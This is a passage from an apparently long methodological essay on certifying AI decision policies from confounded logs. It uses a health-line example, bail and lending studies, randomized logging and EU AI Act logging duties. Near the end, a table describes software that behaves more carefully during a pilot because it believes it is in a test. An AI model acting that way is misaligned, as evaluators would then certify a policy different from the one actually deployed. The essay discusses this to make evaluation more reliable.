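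They also allow a limit on severity, δ (delta). It runs from 0, where the confounded cases would have had the same outcomes as the others, to 1, where any outcome is possible. With 100 confounded referrals, the policy stays below the ceiling only if δ is at most about 0.1, meaning that about one in ten of the gasping callers would enter hospital after self-care advice. A doctor could judge that figure, and in this case would probably reject it as too low.

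Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, combine the share with Tan's limit. They exempt a stated share of the cases under each action from Λ, and the true propensities of those cases can be anything, including 0 or 1. Setting the share to zero gives Tan's model, and setting Λ to 1 gives one much like Bonvini and Kennedy's. For the health line, exempting 5% of the referred callers (the same 100 people) and assuming Λ = 2 for everyone else gives a worst case of 11.2 per 1,000. Relaxing the assumption for the other 9,900 callers adds only 0.2, because nearly all the danger comes from the exempted 100.

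However, Cui and Li estimate a weighted average, in which each case's weight is its true propensity multiplied by one minus that propensity. This gives the most weight to people who could easily have got either action and none to people whose treatment was certain. They do this because the data contain no information about what the other action would have done for someone certain to get one, so the plain average effect could be anything if the outcome has no upper limit. On the health line, this weighting would drop the 100 gasping callers. If the other calls were unconfounded, the weighted admission rate would be 1 per 1,000. That is accurate for the callers it covers, but the proposed policy would send the gasping callers home too. A regulator can keep the plain average, since each caller can contribute at most one admission.

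### Hidden factors that only partly match the harm

A worst-case analysis also assumes that the hidden factor tracks the outcome as closely as possible. Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, question this for studies of matched pairs, using data on smoking from 1964. In each of 122 pairs of a smoker and a non-smoker, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of the pairs it was the smoker. Under Rosenbaum's model, the finding holds up to Γ = 5.59. That calculation treats the hidden factor as a gene variant that every man who died carried and every surviving partner lacked. Known variants are much weaker, with one copy of a risk variant raising the odds of lung cancer by something like 30%.

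Lin and colleagues keep Γ as the limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects smoking, and add a second parameter, g, that limits how closely the factor can match the outcomes. In their simplest version, every man's probability of carrying the variant must lie between g and 1 − g. At g = 0 this is the usual analysis. In the worst case at g = 0.1, the man who died has a 90% chance of carrying the variant and his partner has a 10% chance, so the fully adverse combination occurs in 81% of pairs. The finding then holds up to Γ = 14.45, or up to 8.84 if the hidden factor can also take values between the two extremes.

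The second parameter, g, strongly affects the conclusion. In the simplest version, the chance that the man who died was the smoker approaches 1 − g as Γ grows without limit. In the usual analysis, a hidden factor could explain the result only if that chance reached about 0.85. When g is above about 0.15, the chance stays below that level, so no hidden factor of this kind could explain the result, however strongly it affected smoking. Anyone who persuades a regulator to accept g = 0.2 therefore doesn't need to justify a limit on Γ.

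A value above zero is easy to defend for genes but harder to defend for a nurse's judgement, because the nurse's job is to notice who is in danger. On the original health line, about 86% of the callers who would have entered hospital after self-care advice sounded unwell, so the match between sounding unwell and entering hospital was close but imperfect. A more skilful nurse would bring the match closer to perfect, and assuming a loose match would then understate the risk.

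### Which claims the limits can support

Average limits are best for claims about quantities that vary across the whole population, such as mean waiting time or mean cost per call. They could support the claim that a new policy doesn't lengthen waits on average, even if a few logged decisions were badly confounded. They are a poor basis for an upper bound on rare harms.

A share-based limit suits a certificate if the operator can count the decisions that might have had a hidden reason. If the software records every override and makes its own choices using only the logged context, the number of overrides is an upper limit on the number of confounded calls. The health line could then certify its policy without Λ if there were at most 10 overrides in the 10,000 calls. If there were hundreds, it would also need a limit on how ill those callers were. Cui and Li's weighted version supports a narrower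 claim, about callers for whom either action was a real possibility.

The analysis by Lin and colleagues tests whether an action has any effect at all. It could help an investigator decide whether an AI system's advice caused a cluster of injuries, but it doesn't produce a harm rate to compare with a ceiling.

Tan's limit remains the natural choice for a ceiling that must hold in every recorded group, if someone can explain why no decision could have exceeded the limit. The operating rules sometimes explain this. Suppose the software recommends self-care for the whole class, and the nurse can override it on only a randomly chosen half of the calls. Every caller then has at least an even chance of getting self-care advice, so the true odds of that advice cannot fall below 1, a quarter of the nominal odds of 4. For a rare harm only this side of Tan's limit matters, so Λ = 4 is enough, and the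 worst case is 1.6 per 1,000, below the ceiling. The drawback is that half of the callers who are gasping for breath would get no help from the nurse.

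## The case for experiments and complete records instead

In the last example, Λ = 4 was enough because chance decided which calls the nurse could override. Randomizing the advice itself, with no overrides, brings Λ down to 1. Suppose the software gives self-care advice by a random draw whose probability depends only on the recorded context, and nobody can change the result. Two callers with the same context then have the same probability of getting the advice, however they sound. The true propensity equals the nominal one by design, so nobody has to argue about the value of Λ.

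Some people therefore think developers should produce logs of this kind instead of guessing how bad the confounding in other logs might be. Where random draws are impossible, they think developers should at least record everything that influenced the action.

### Random draws with recorded probabilities

The idea developed in online advertising and news, where companies had enormous logs that were hard to interpret. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, give an example from the search engine Bing. They wanted to know whether a popular ad at the top of the page draws clicks away from the ad below it. The second ad got clicks on 7.5% of pages when the top ad looked popular and on 6.2% when it didn't, so a popular top ad seemed to help. But when they split the pages by how attractive the second ad was, it got fewer clicks in both groups when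 the top ad looked popular, falling from 5.1% to 4.8% in one and from 18.1% to 15.6% in the other. The likely reason for the reversal is that people who are shopping click more on every ad. Another unrecorded factor could reverse the conclusion again.

Choosing actions at random removes this worry, because if dice alone determine the action, no common cause, known or unknown, can explain a link between the action and the outcome. Bottou and colleagues tested this on 22 million search result pages over five weeks. An ad needed a minimum score to appear above the search results, and the software multiplied that minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. By reweighting the pages, they estimated what would have happened with minimum scores 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages where the minimum scores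 were actually about 18% lower. The random draws slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

The weights depended only on the probabilities of the random number, because everything else in the system cancelled out of the ratio. A developer can therefore randomise one component of a complicated system without modelling the rest. The method still needs overlap, and the estimates became very uncertain for minimum scores outside the range the draws covered. The estimates also leave out how users and advertisers would react to a permanent change.

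The probabilities have to be right, which is harder than it sounds. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft system that records the context, the action and the action's probability at the moment of decision, and adds the outcome later. They had seen many such records go wrong, and they reproduced the failures with data from the news site MSN. With correct records, a policy's estimated performance was always within 5% of its performance on test data. With faulty ones, the two differed by these factors:

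| Failure | Factor |
|---|---|
| Another process changed the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Clicks on some articles arrived earlier than clicks on others | 1.3 |
| User demographics went missing | 2.4 |
| Someone overrode 10% of the choices, and the log kept the old probabilities | 3.0 |
| The chosen action leaked into the recorded context | 8.7 |

At MSN, editors sometimes override the software by locking a breaking story in place, much as the nurse overrides the software on the health line. The remedy is to log the software's own choice with its probability and store the override separately. An analyst could then estimate how a new recommendation policy would perform on the health line with the nurse still listening in, because any override counts as part of the recommendation's effect. The estimate would not apply to a line without the nurse. For that, the analyst would have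 to compare callers by the advice they finally received, and the nurse's hidden reasons for overriding would again confound the comparison.

Researchers can also use one randomised log to evaluate many policies. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so testing a million policies instead of a thousand takes roughly twice as much data. An ordinary A/B test needs new users for every policy. However, a randomised log is useful only if every action of interest keeps some chance of being chosen. MSN randomised a third of its choices, which was acceptable because the worst result was that a reader saw an uninteresting article.

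### When users choose the model and also judge it

Companies that offer several language models can't easily randomise every request, because users want to pick a model themselves. Their choices are a source of hidden confounding. For example, a service might offer a terse model and a wordy one, and a fifth of its users might like short answers. These users would rate the terse model 0.9 and the wordy one 0.5, while everyone else would rate them 0.5 and 0.7. If all users pick the model they prefer, the terse model averages 0.9 in the log and the wordy one 0.7. But if every user rated both models, the terse model would average 0.58 and the wordy one 0.66.

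Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, deal with this by combining the log with two other sources. In a small experiment, the software assigns models at random and users rate the results. This gives a scoring rule r*(x, m), the average rating for output m in response to prompt x. The developer then replays stored prompts through every model to see what each would have written. The value of model a for prompt x is:

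value(x, a) = average of r*(x, M) over the outputs M that model a produces for x

Averaging the experiment's ratings over prompts gives the model's overall value. Ratings from the log can't replace the experiment's ratings, even for the same prompt and output, because the logged ratings come from people who chose the model that wrote the output.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, the assignment of models is unrelated to users' hidden characteristics.
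2. Replay produces outputs with the same probabilities as live use, and only outputs that could have occurred in the experiment. (Internal choices that replay can't reproduce would violate this.)
3. The log, the experiment and later use all measure the same outcome, and a given kind of user would judge a given output the same way in each.
4. Once the prompt and the model are fixed, the user's hidden characteristics don't affect what the model writes.
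5. The prompts in the experiment come from the population that the developer wants to know about.

The model must also affect the rating only through its output. This condition fails if users see the model's name and rate the brand.

A large enough experiment does not need replay, because random assignment already makes each model's average rating a fair estimate of its value. But 200 ratings spread over 20 models give only ten per model. With replay, a rating of one model's output also helps to score similar outputs from the others.

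The log is not needed to make the comparison fair, but it can reduce the error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using it. In their main test, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles and a language model judged the summaries. The logs had 2,000 or 20,000 entries and the experiments 20 or 200. Regret is the quality lost by using the system that a method rated best for an article instead of the one that really was best. The table shows each method's average rank over 48 settings and how far its regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting:

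| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools logged and experimental ratings, with a weight tuned on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses logged ratings alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Ignores the log | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Starts from the log and uses the experiment to correct it | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts from the log and fits the remaining error to both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
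| Representation-EXP | Takes only useful features from the log, and ratings from the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Pooling the log with the experiment did best overall, but the log helped mainly when the experiment was very small. Under the simpler of two scoring schemes, with 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental ratings, pooling had a regret of 0.0128 and the experiment alone had 0.0170. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better than pooling, with a regret of 0.0121. The pattern was similar in a separate simulation with a known true answer and 20,000 log entries. Pooling did better at all six levels of confounding when there were 20 experimental ratings, but the experiment alone did better at five of the six when there were 100.

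The confounded log alone could come second because picking a good summariser only requires getting the order roughly right, whereas certifying a system depends on the value itself. When Jin and Syrgkanis measured how closely four of the methods estimated each system's average score, Representation-EXP was the most accurate despite having the worst regret. Its typical error was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.048 for the log alone and for pooling, and 0.084 for the experiment alone. A developer who chose a method for its low regret could therefore end up with a poor estimate of how safe a system is.

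The best method also depends on the definition of success. A second test used AI-written fixes for real software bugs. When the score did not include whether a fix worked, Representation-EXP had 0.0039 lower regret than the better of pooling and using the log alone. When working fixes counted fully, its regret was 0.0415 higher. Both tests used real outputs but simulated logs and experiments, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised test before any deployment.

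### Conversations and agents

The theorem covers one prompt and one answer. In a conversation, the user's hidden characteristics affect the follow-up messages, which affect what the model writes next, so the fourth assumption fails. An anxious caller to the health line might ask more questions than a calm one with the same symptoms, making the transcript longer. The outcomes after long transcripts would then come mostly from anxious callers, even in the randomised experiment, and the scoring rule would be wrong for everyone else. Replay also fails, because the log contains the caller's replies to the old model, not what the caller would have said to the new one. A system that remembers earlier sessions has the same problem unless the stored prompt includes everything it remembers.

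Random assignment still works in these cases. If the software assigns one model at random for a whole call, the average outcomes under each model remain comparable. The developer loses only the help of replay, so the experiment has to be large enough on its own.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces plain replay with a simulator. The simulator learns from past sessions how an environment such as a shopping website responds, then responds to the new agent's actions turn by turn. Errors can still build up from step to step, and a simulator trained on a confounded log may learn the confounding.

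Software makes many of the choices inside AI products. A router, for example, sends each query to one of several models. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for the router's choices. Developers who run their own router can answer it by logging exactly what the router used and the probability of each choice, which isn't possible for developers who only have someone else's log.

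An agent's log needs more detail, because the agent retrieves documents, calls tools and passes work to other models before it produces a result. Frauen and colleagues treat each of these steps as an action with its own intermediate output. Query difficulty or user type can confound any step, and a final pass or fail doesn't show which step went wrong. The researchers suggest recording inputs, execution traces, tool use and outputs, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test how much confounding such records would remove.

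### Information that was available only in the past

A complete record may include things that the new system won't know. A hospital's records may contain patients' social circumstances, for instance, which a decision tool may not be allowed to use. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study this situation. It is tempting to delete the columns that the new system can't use, but that turns recorded confounders back into hidden ones. Their weights instead use different information in the numerator and the denominator (shown here for a single decision):

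weight = π(A | X) / e(A | X, U)

The target policy's probability depends only on what will be available at deployment, while the propensity uses everything in the log.

Suppose the original nurse had ticked a box for every caller who sounded unwell, and the operator now wants to run the line without a nurse. If the log has a column for those ticks, these weights give the correct rate of 2.3 admissions per 1,000. An analyst who deleted that column would get 1 per 1,000 again.

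Since the log contains the missing information, an analyst can also estimate how much it would improve decisions at deployment. Kim and colleagues learn one policy with the information and one without it on half of the log, then compare them on the other half. They tried a version of this on simulated Alzheimer's patients, withholding a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers. Knowing the subtype improved the policy's value by 6.05 points (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), while none of the others made a clear difference. An operator could use this estimate to decide whether it is worth paying someone to listen to the calls. However, the method assumes that the log contains every confounder, so it only helps operators who kept complete records.

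With an incomplete log, the analyst can sometimes use an instrument or a proxy. An instrument changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. The nurse on duty could be one, if callers reach the nurses at random and the nurses don't influence callers' health in other ways. A proxy is a recorded trace of the hidden factor, such as the number of pauses in a call as a sign of breathlessness. Liao and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence from several datasets by solving equations for "bridge functions" of the recorded variables, which replace the hidden factor in the calculation. This can give a single estimate without any Λ, but the analyst must instead defend the validity of the instrument or proxy, which the log alone can't prove.

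### What the law requires operators to log

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. Article 12, which contains this duty, sets minimum contents for the records only for remote biometric identification. Those contents include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require records of the probabilities of a system's actions, or of what a human noticed before overriding it.

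These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Even after these dates, an operator could comply with Article 12 and still have a badly confounded log. A regulator who wants Λ to be 1 by design would have to ask for action probabilities and separate records of overrides.

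### Experiments on actions that may do harm

Randomly assigning medical care can be unethical. If the health line gave self-care advice at random to 80% of callers, 1,600 of the 2,000 who sounded unwell would get it, instead of 500. At 10 admissions per 1,000 callers, the extra 1,100 would add about 11 hospital admissions after self-care advice, though some of those callers might have entered hospital after a referral too.

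The proposed policy would give the same advice to all 2,000 callers, so anyone who objects to testing that advice on some of them has at least as much reason to object to the policy. An experiment exposes fewer people and can stop early. The nurse could also exclude callers who sound unwell before random assignment, as long as the software records each exclusion. The certificate would then cover only the remaining callers, and the exclusions would be a gap in overlap, with a known number of callers, instead of a hidden confounder.

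Size is a harder problem. Suppose the line gives self-care advice to 6,000 randomly chosen callers without overrides, and the regulator approves the policy only if the upper 95% confidence limit (one-sided) is below 2 admissions per 1,000. That allows at most 6 admissions. A policy with a true rate of 2.3 per 1,000 would pass less than 2% of the time, but a safe one with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 would pass only about 61% of the time. With 12,000 callers and at most 15 admissions, the safe policy's chance rises to about 84%. For much rarer harms, the required numbers become impractical. (A trial that is too small to certify a policy may still refute a Λ that is too low.)

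If the true rate were 2.3 per 1,000, the 6,000 callers would have about 14 admissions, compared with about 8 under current practice, at 1.4 per 1,000. The test would therefore cause five or six extra admissions, while adopting the policy without a test would cause about nine extra for every 10,000 calls until someone noticed.

Experiments also take time, and the world may change before they finish. Agarwal and colleagues found that a news policy trained on one day's data got 73% as many clicks as a fresh one on the next day, and 46% on the day after. But logs go out of date too, whatever Λ the analyst assumes. An operator can continuously randomize a small share of decisions, so that recent data are always available and the next update may not need a new experiment.

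Liu and colleagues warn that running a new agent live can have irreversible side effects. Some actions, such as deleting a hospital's records, are too dangerous to try even once in a randomized experiment. A developer can test them in a simulated environment, but a log from real use will not contain them, so the operator has to block them or leave them out of the certificate.

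## Does the human operator's unlogged information stay within a bound?

Where an experiment is impractical, the regulator has only the log, and many logs record decisions that a person made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes AI scores in courts, hospitals and welfare offices as advice to people who make the final decision. In one large pilot, researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions for jobseekers, and those caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. A log from such an office mostly contains the caseworkers' own decisions, even though the process appears to be AI-assisted, and those decisions may rest on unlogged information from jobseekers.

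A moderate Λ, such as 2 or 3, is large enough only if people like these caseworkers know little that matters and isn't in the log. Supporters of the worst-case bound hope this is true, while critics of a uniform limit expect operators to know a great deal about a few cases.

### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

In the selective labels problem, the log contains outcomes only for cases that a human allowed to proceed. For example, a judge has to release a defendant before the court can learn whether the defendant would return for trial, and a bank has to make a loan before it can learn whether the applicant would repay.

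Bail decisions are a special case of the missing potential outcome. A jailed defendant can't miss a court date, so the outcome of jailing is known in advance and only the outcome of release can be missing. An analyst can use the log to calculate what would have happened if judges had jailed more people, but not if they had released more, because the log records what defendants did when free only for those who were released.

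The health line's proposal is of the harder kind, because it would give self-care advice to the 2,000 callers whom the nurse held back.

### Bail judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. An algorithm was trained to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The judges also saw how defendants behaved and what they wore. They released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date.

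The researchers used differences in judges' leniency to get around the missing outcomes. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, chance more or less determined which judge heard a case, so lenient and strict judges faced similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. Starting from the people those judges released, the researchers let the algorithm jail the riskiest until it had jailed as many as a stricter group of judges did. The lenient judges had released all of these people, so the log contained every outcome the comparison needed.

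They also built a rule that imitates the judges. It predicts from the recorded facts how likely a judge is to release each defendant, and jails those with the lowest chance. The table compares each stricter group of judges with the most lenient fifth:

| Judges, by leniency | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fewer missed court dates: judges | Algorithm | Imitation of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
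| Second fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 13.4% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 18.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 25.4% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 39.9% |

A model that imitated judges' decisions did better than the judges, even though it had no data on what they saw in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded factors that sway judges, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, are noise.

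Noise of this kind affects Λ only under some choices of U. If U includes the judge's mood, and many decisions depend on mood, the probability of release given U is far from the nominal propensity, so Λ is large. But mood doesn't affect whether a defendant returns to court, so it isn't a confounder. When U is the potential outcome, Λ depends only on how strongly the judge's decisions are related to that outcome, so a judge who decides erratically has a low Λ.

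Another check bears on this more directly. The researchers trained a model on the people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. If judges could spot hidden danger, the stricter ones would have held back more of the dangerous defendants, and the people they released would have done better than predicted. In fact, predictions and outcomes were close in all four groups and across the whole range of risk. (Lenient judges with a better eye for danger could have masked the effect, but the two influences would have had to cancel out in every group.)

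Replacing the judges altogether would also mean releasing people whom they had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues first assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records, in which case the algorithm would reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. They then supposed that some of the jailed were riskier than released defendants with similar records. At each level of predicted risk, they kept the original assumption up to the share of defendants that the most lenient judges released, and multiplied the risk of anyone beyond that share by a factor α. For a yes-or-no harm, this allows those people at least as much hidden risk as setting Λ = α would.

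The reduction was still 21.2% at α = 2 and 18.4% at α = 3. Even if every one of these people would have missed court, the paper reports a reduction of 14.4%. (The rates printed alongside, 10.5% of all defendants against 11.3% under the judges, imply a reduction of only about 7%.)

The bail study's result holds up well mainly because most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the log records what those people did. The health line's proposal has no such gain because it only removes the nurse's referrals. The bail study is therefore little reassurance for the health line's operator, even if nurses are no better than judges at using what they notice.

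Other research also finds that people often use their discretion badly. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a study in which many judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, and a review of 106 experiments in which humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. However, someone who makes poor decisions may still know something that the log leaves out.

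### Testing for expertise outside the record

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen with an example in which an outcome depends equally on a recorded factor and an unrecorded one. An algorithm uses the recorded factor precisely. An expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low, and also makes random mistakes. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert's judgement contains information that no algorithm could extract from the record. So judges in New York may have known something extra even though the imitation rule succeeded. Its success shows that whatever they knew improved their decisions less than the accompanying noise worsened them.

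Their test looks for such information without comparing accuracy. If experts use only the recorded context, plus chance, then among cases with the same context their decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes. The test works like this:

1. Pair up cases with the same recorded context, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the experts' errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the experts' two decisions. Then count the errors again.
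4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real decisions, settling ties by a coin toss. If the share is very small, such as below 5%, conclude that the experts used something outside the record.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding in the emergency department of a large academic hospital system. The recorded context was the nine inputs to a common risk score, the expert decision was whether to admit the patient, and the outcome was whether the patient should, in retrospect, have been hospitalized. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information the score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

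This is direct evidence of hidden information in a medical decision, but it doesn't give a value for Λ. Suppose a hospital has 20 pairs of patients in which one needed admission, the other didn't, and the physicians admitted exactly one. If they chose correctly in 15 pairs, coin tosses would do at least as well about 2% of the time. The same is true if physicians at another hospital chose correctly in 115 of 200 such pairs. The evidence of hidden information is equally strong in both hospitals, but the odds of choosing correctly are 3 to 1 in the first and 1.35 to 1 in the second.

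Those odds are more informative about confounding than the p-value is. If they were the same for every pair, they would equal Rosenbaum's Γ with the patient's true need as the hidden confounder. But they are an average, and Γ and Λ must cover the most extreme case. Physicians could produce the same 15 out of 20 by knowing the true need of a few patients with certainty and guessing for the rest.

Poor matching can also trigger the test. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm at threshold t is at most:

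t + [ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ ] + 1/(K + 1)

L is the number of pairs, K is the number of shuffled versions, and ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from one in which a swap would be equally likely either way. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.001 raises the limit by 9.5 percentage points. A positive result applies only to the chosen record. Some of the information the physicians used may have been elsewhere in the hospital's files, where an analyst could recover it.

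The health line can't run this test on the harm the regulator cares about. The self-care outcome is missing for every referred caller, so the health line can't count the errors after a swap. Alur and colleagues could judge each decision in retrospect for both admitted and discharged patients.

### Loans that were never made

An analyst who can't measure the hidden information can still vary its assumed size and see which conclusions still hold. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for credit scores at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, using 372,346 personal loan applications from July 2017 to July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those borrowers defaulted within five months.

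One paper limits outcomes instead of decisions. Among applicants with the same recorded context, the default rate of those who got no loan may be at most m times the rate of those who did. The paper writes m as Γ, but this is not Rosenbaum's Γ. It limits outcomes because it is difficult to say how hidden factors influenced the past choices of judges, doctors or managers. This is harder still for loans, because the bank has to make an offer and the applicant has to accept it. An applicant with a better offer from another bank may not accept.

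For a rare harm, Tan's model leads to the same limit, with m equal to Λ. The advantage of m is that we can ask a credit officer about it directly, for example whether people who got no loan could default twice as often as similar people who did.

Rambachan and colleagues tried values of m up to 3, and the conclusions differed in how well they held up:

- Suppose the bank lends only to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk. Moving from m = 1 to m = 2 when building the score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.
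- An ordinary credit score ranked applicants with an accuracy of 0.637 (where 0.5 is guessing) if there was no hidden confounding. At m = 1.5 it could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.
- The score's squared error was 24% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it. The ranges for the two groups stayed apart until m reached 1.69.

The last of these, 1.69, is a breakdown value, and the data don't show whether it is high or low for this bank. The researchers chose their values of m to illustrate the method and leave that judgement to people who know the lending process. The share of missing outcomes also matters a lot. If all applicants had the same recorded context, the default rate from lending to everyone could be as high as 3.3% at m = 2 and 4.7% at m = 3, because two thirds of applicants never got a loan.

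### Randomising the advice

An experiment can leave the human in charge and vary only what the human is told. Guerdan and colleagues describe one such design, in which Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2024) randomly assign cases to a decision-maker with or without an algorithm's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues use it to compare how well the human decides with the algorithm's help and how well either would decide alone.

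Random assignment makes the comparison between humans with and without advice fair, but it does not by itself ensure a fair comparison with the algorithm alone. Suppose the health line shows the nurse the software's recommendation for 10,000 callers in our class and hides it for another 10,000. With the recommendation, the nurse gives self-care advice to 8,000 callers, and 8 of them enter hospital. Without it, the nurse gives that advice to 7,000.

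The software alone would have sent all of these callers home. Without any assumption about the callers the nurse referred, the first group gives Manski's upper bound of 200.8 admissions per 1,000. The second group's bound is above 300 because the nurse referred 30% of those callers. Both bounds must hold, so the upper bound remains 200.8. The experiment shows whether the nurse should see the recommendation, but it provides little evidence about what would happen without the nurse.

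### Conclusions that need no limit at all

Sometimes a regulator can reach a conclusion whatever the human knew. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when some outcomes are missing. An algorithm is on their frontier if no other algorithm improves accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without doing worse on another of these three measures.

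The missing outcomes affect both the algorithm's accuracy and the frontier it has to reach, so an analyst must fill them in the same way for both and consider every possible way of doing so. Liu, Molinari and Velez reduce this to a manageable calculation when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means that both groups get a favourable decision equally often. If the current algorithm is off the frontier under every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

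This would let a regulator reject an algorithm without any debate about Λ. It wouldn't certify an algorithm as safe, because an algorithm on the frontier may still do too much harm. Estimating the frontier exactly also requires assuming that, given the recorded context, missing outcomes are like observed ones, which amounts to Λ = 1.

### Where a moderate limit is defensible

The bail study offers the strongest support for a moderate Λ. Judges had plenty of unrecorded information, but it hardly improved how well their decisions tracked the outcome. A Λ of 2 or 3 is reasonable for operators who see little that the log omits, or whose extra impressions predict the harm poorly, provided someone has checked this by comparing strict and lenient operators. The study of bleeding patients is a reason not to assume the same in medicine. A moderate Λ is hardest to defend when an organisation employs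 the operator specifically to notice what the software can't, as the health line does.

Asking operators to record their reasons would help, but only if they do so whichever action they choose. Suppose the original nurse had to give a reason for each referral and wrote "sounded unwell" for 1,500 callers. The other 500 callers who sounded unwell got self-care advice, so their calls would have no note. Every call with the note would then be a referral, and the log would lack overlap. The nurse should instead rate how each caller sounds before choosing an action, at least on a random sample of calls.

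When cases are randomly assigned to operators, we can estimate how much the operators know. Suppose a second nurse takes calls from the same random queue and gives self-care advice to 9,000 of 10,000 callers in the class, 13 of whom enter hospital. The first nurse gave it to 8,000, 8 of whom entered hospital. If the second nurse would also have given self-care advice to everyone the first nurse did, the extra 1,000 self-care calls led to 5 extra admissions. That is five times the rate among the first nurse's self-care callers, so the first nurse was withholding self-care advice from callers who were more ill. In New York, the same kind of comparison gives a multiple close to 1.

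For the first nurse's log, Λ is therefore at least 2.5, even if none of the 1,000 callers whom the second nurse still referred would have been admitted to hospital. If those callers are as ill as the extra 1,000, Λ is 5, and the policy would lead to 18 admissions. If they are twice as ill, it would lead to 23 and exceed the ceiling of 20.

With so few admissions, the gap between 8 and 13 could easily be chance. If each nurse had taken 100,000 such calls, with 80 and 130 admissions, the extra callers' rate would be between about 2 and 8 per 1,000. Even then, the comparison would establish nothing certain about callers whom every nurse refers, just as the New York data contain no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. A human operator is most likely to know something decisive in those cases. To cover them, whoever runs the line needs an experiment or a rule that gives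 every caller some chance of self-care advice. Otherwise, the certificate has to leave those callers out.

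## Do the AI system's own unrecorded choices stay within a bound?

Many logs come from software that chose on its own, often an earlier version of the system that an operator wants to certify. No nurse's impressions influence these choices, and developers can rerun software on an old call, which they can't do with a nurse. Hidden confounding can still remain, because an AI system can act on information that the log omits. The system can also do several different things that the log records under one name.

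Suppose an AI system now runs the health line without a nurse. It listens to each call and chooses between self-care advice and a referral. The log looks the same as before: 8,000 of 10,000 callers with the same recorded context got self-care advice, and 8 of those 8,000 entered hospital. The operator again proposes self-care advice for everyone, and the ceiling is still 2 admissions per 1,000. How far the regulator can trust a worst-case bound depends on what the log left out:

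| What the log omits | Example | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The software gives everyone in the class an 80% chance of self-care advice | None, because Λ is 1 |
| Inputs | The software hears that a caller is breathless | Λ has to cover the hidden confounding |
| Further steps | The software books a follow-up call for some callers | One label covers several actions, and Λ does not limit how much they differ |
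| The system's belief that it is in a test | The software is more careful during a pilot | The log describes a different policy, which no Λ covers |

Tan doesn't discuss software. The four cases and the health-line figures follow from Tan's definitions, but they aren't in the 2006 paper.

### Random draws and missing inputs

A random number that decides between self-care advice and a referral isn't a confounder, even if the log doesn't store it, because it is unrelated to how ill the caller is.

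This holds only if the probability of self-care advice depends on nothing outside the recorded context, and if the draw affects the caller only through the choice of action. Language models can violate the second condition because they usually pick each word by a random draw, and one early draw can change both the model's choice of action and the content of its advice.

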